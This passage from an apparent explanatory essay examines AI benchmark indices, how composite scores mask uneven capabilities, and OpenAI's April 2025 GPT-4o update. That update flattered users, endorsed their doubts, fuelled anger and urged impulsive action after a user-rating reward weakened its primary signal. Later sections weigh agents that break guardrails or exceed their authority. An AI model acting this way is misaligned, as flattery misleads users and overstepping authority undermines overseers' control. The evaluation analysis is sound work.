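| AA-Briefcase | Knowledge work | 15% | Meeting set criteria and beating other models on analysis and presentation |
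| AutomationBench-AA | Knowledge work | 5% | Completing objectives without breaking any guardrail |
| GDP.pdf | Knowledge work | 5% | Meeting every criterion for a task |
| FrontierCode | Coding | 15% | Passing tests and a rubric without failing any blocking check |
| Terminal-Bench | Coding | 10% | Passing tests |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Science | 15% | Passing tests |
| CritPt | Science | 10% | Correct answers |
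| AA-Omniscience | General | 15% | Correct answers and few hallucinations |
| HLE-Diamond | General | 10% | Correct answers |

Several of the tests have minimum standards. In AutomationBench-AA, an agent works with simulated business software such as email and spreadsheets. An agent that completes nine of ten objectives normally scores 90% on the task, but it scores zero if it breaks a guardrail, which is a condition that is met at the start and must stay met. GDP.pdf has an average of about 13 criteria per task, and a model must meet all of them to pass. If it had a 95% chance of meeting each one independently, it would pass only about half of the tasks.

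These standards have limited effect on the index as a whole, because gains on one benchmark can offset losses on another. A model that broke a guardrail in every AutomationBench-AA task would lose at most 5 index points, and could recover them by getting another third of the tasks right in Terminal-Bench-Science.

An overall score can also hide an uneven profile. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general tasks, with an overall score of 26.0. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same overall score, but it would score much lower for knowledge work and twice as high for science.

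The total depends on weights that Artificial Analysis revises. Version 4.3 gave 30% each to agents and general tasks and 20% each to coding and scientific reasoning. Those weights would raise Mistral Large 4's total to 28.1 if knowledge work replaced the old agents category. A difference of two points can matter near the top of the list, where Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Opus 4.8 at 56 and GPT-5.5 at 55 in June 2026.

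The index mainly uses English text. Artificial Analysis separately reports results for other languages, visual reasoning and speech, along with the cost and time per task. It also runs two tests of health advice that do not count towards the index. None of the nine tests in the index measures whether a model flatters people or how it responds to someone in distress, so a model could get worse in either respect without losing points.

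Artificial Analysis says its index has limitations and may not suit every use, but is confident that no existing metric gives a more useful overall comparison. Someone choosing among dozens of models needs a way to narrow the list. The company has also raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 40% to 45% to make the index harder to game.

### An index estimated from many benchmarks

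Epoch AI compiles its Capabilities Index by fitting a statistical model to results from 59 benchmarks, and has so far scored 264 AI models. The 13 evaluations that Epoch runs itself cover mathematics, science, coding, factual recall, chess and other games and puzzles. They include SWE-bench Verified, even though Epoch labels it "Flawed", and both the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics.

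School examiners have long used similar statistical models. The usual form gives each test taker one level of ability and each test a level of difficulty, choosing the levels that best fit all the results. This lets examiners compare people who took different tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. The same method is useful for AI because few AI models have been tested on every benchmark, and older benchmarks become too easy to separate the best models.

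Summarizing benchmark results as a single level of ability makes sense if the results share a common cause, and many AI capabilities do seem to improve together. But a quality that varies independently of general capability has little effect on the summary, even if someone adds a test for it. A model that hallucinates less, for example, might score no higher on the index. Such an index is better suited to tracking general progress than to deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

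### Several numbers instead of one

In 2022, researchers at Stanford University published HELM, a benchmark that reported accuracy alongside calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Readers could see when a model was accurate but poorly calibrated, though HELM still covered only the qualities its designers had chosen.

After reviewing 373 studies and examining ten models, Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting three kinds of safety evidence separately: what a model can do, how robust its behaviour is, and what its developer discloses about oversight. Averaging the three would let a detailed safety report raise the score of a model that is easy to misuse.

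Separate figures leave readers to weigh the results themselves, and many will look for one number anyway. A compromise is to make composites for different users. Artificial Analysis' *Methodik der Fähigkeitsindizes* describes indices for uses such as law, health care and finance. A hospital can start from a score built on relevant tasks, though it still has to check what that score leaves out.

Small differences in benchmark scores are often uninformative, whatever the format. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They also cite a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had become poor at separating the leading models. A developer who chooses between two versions because of a one-point difference may be accepting a real loss in an unmeasured quality when the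 measured gain is only noise.

### Choosing which version to release

The arithmetic of animal breeding also applies to choosing the best of several model versions. Suppose a developer has 20 versions whose composite scores follow a bell curve. The highest score will average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between the composite and calibration is −0.3, the chosen version's calibration will average 0.56 standard deviations worse than a randomly picked version's. If the correlation is +0.3, it will be better by the same amount.

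Developers normally check more than a version's score before releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed updates to ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI ran automatic evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and had experienced staff try out each new model. Safety evaluations could block a release, but mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also evaluated hallucination and deception, mainly to track progress. Finally, it ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one.

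### A flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, passed this review. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model praised people excessively, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

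In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called that explanation "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer account that followed a few days later.

According to the second account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. People sometimes prefer to hear that they are right, so the ratings probably made the problem worse.

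An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The table shows the combined reward for three weights on the ratings.

| Weight on user ratings | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
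| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If the weight starts at 20% and two changes each add 10 percentage points, the frank reply still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering reply scores higher after both. The training fault in this example is misweighting, since the primary reward still penalizes flattery but its weight is now too low for the frank reply to score higher.

The fault in OpenAI's review was that none of its release evaluations tracked flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and had research under way on related problems such as emotional reliance. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But the A/B test relied partly on the same kind of user approval as the new reward. A model trained to win approval was likely to do well on it, so a good result was weak evidence that the training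 had worked as intended.

Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable figures and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. A flattery test might not have changed the outcome, because OpenAI could have overruled a bad result just as it overruled its testers. The company would also have needed to treat flattery as a reason to stop a release.

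OpenAI said it would add flattery evaluations to its launch review and treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results were good and the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight, let some users try certain models early, and publish known limitations with each update.

The episode clearly shows that favourable overall results can coexist with a serious fault in a quality nobody measured. The evidence about the cause is weak, because OpenAI called its account an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the new reward while keeping the other changes. OpenAI did not report in either post how often the model flattered users before and after the update. One case also cannot show how common such failures are. Outsiders heard about this one because the flattery was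 obvious within days, whereas a small decline in calibration might never attract attention.

### When a test stops a release

If a developer tested separately whether an AI agent stays within its authority, and cancelled a release when the result was poor, high scores on other benchmarks could not make up for the failure.

If a developer cancelled a release because tests showed an agent exceeding its authority, the case would fit the argument for separate tests that can block a release, but it couldn't establish that a formal rule made the difference. Such an agent can do direct damage, so the developer might have cancelled the release without a rule. And because the model would never reach the public, nobody could compare its test results with its behavior in public use.
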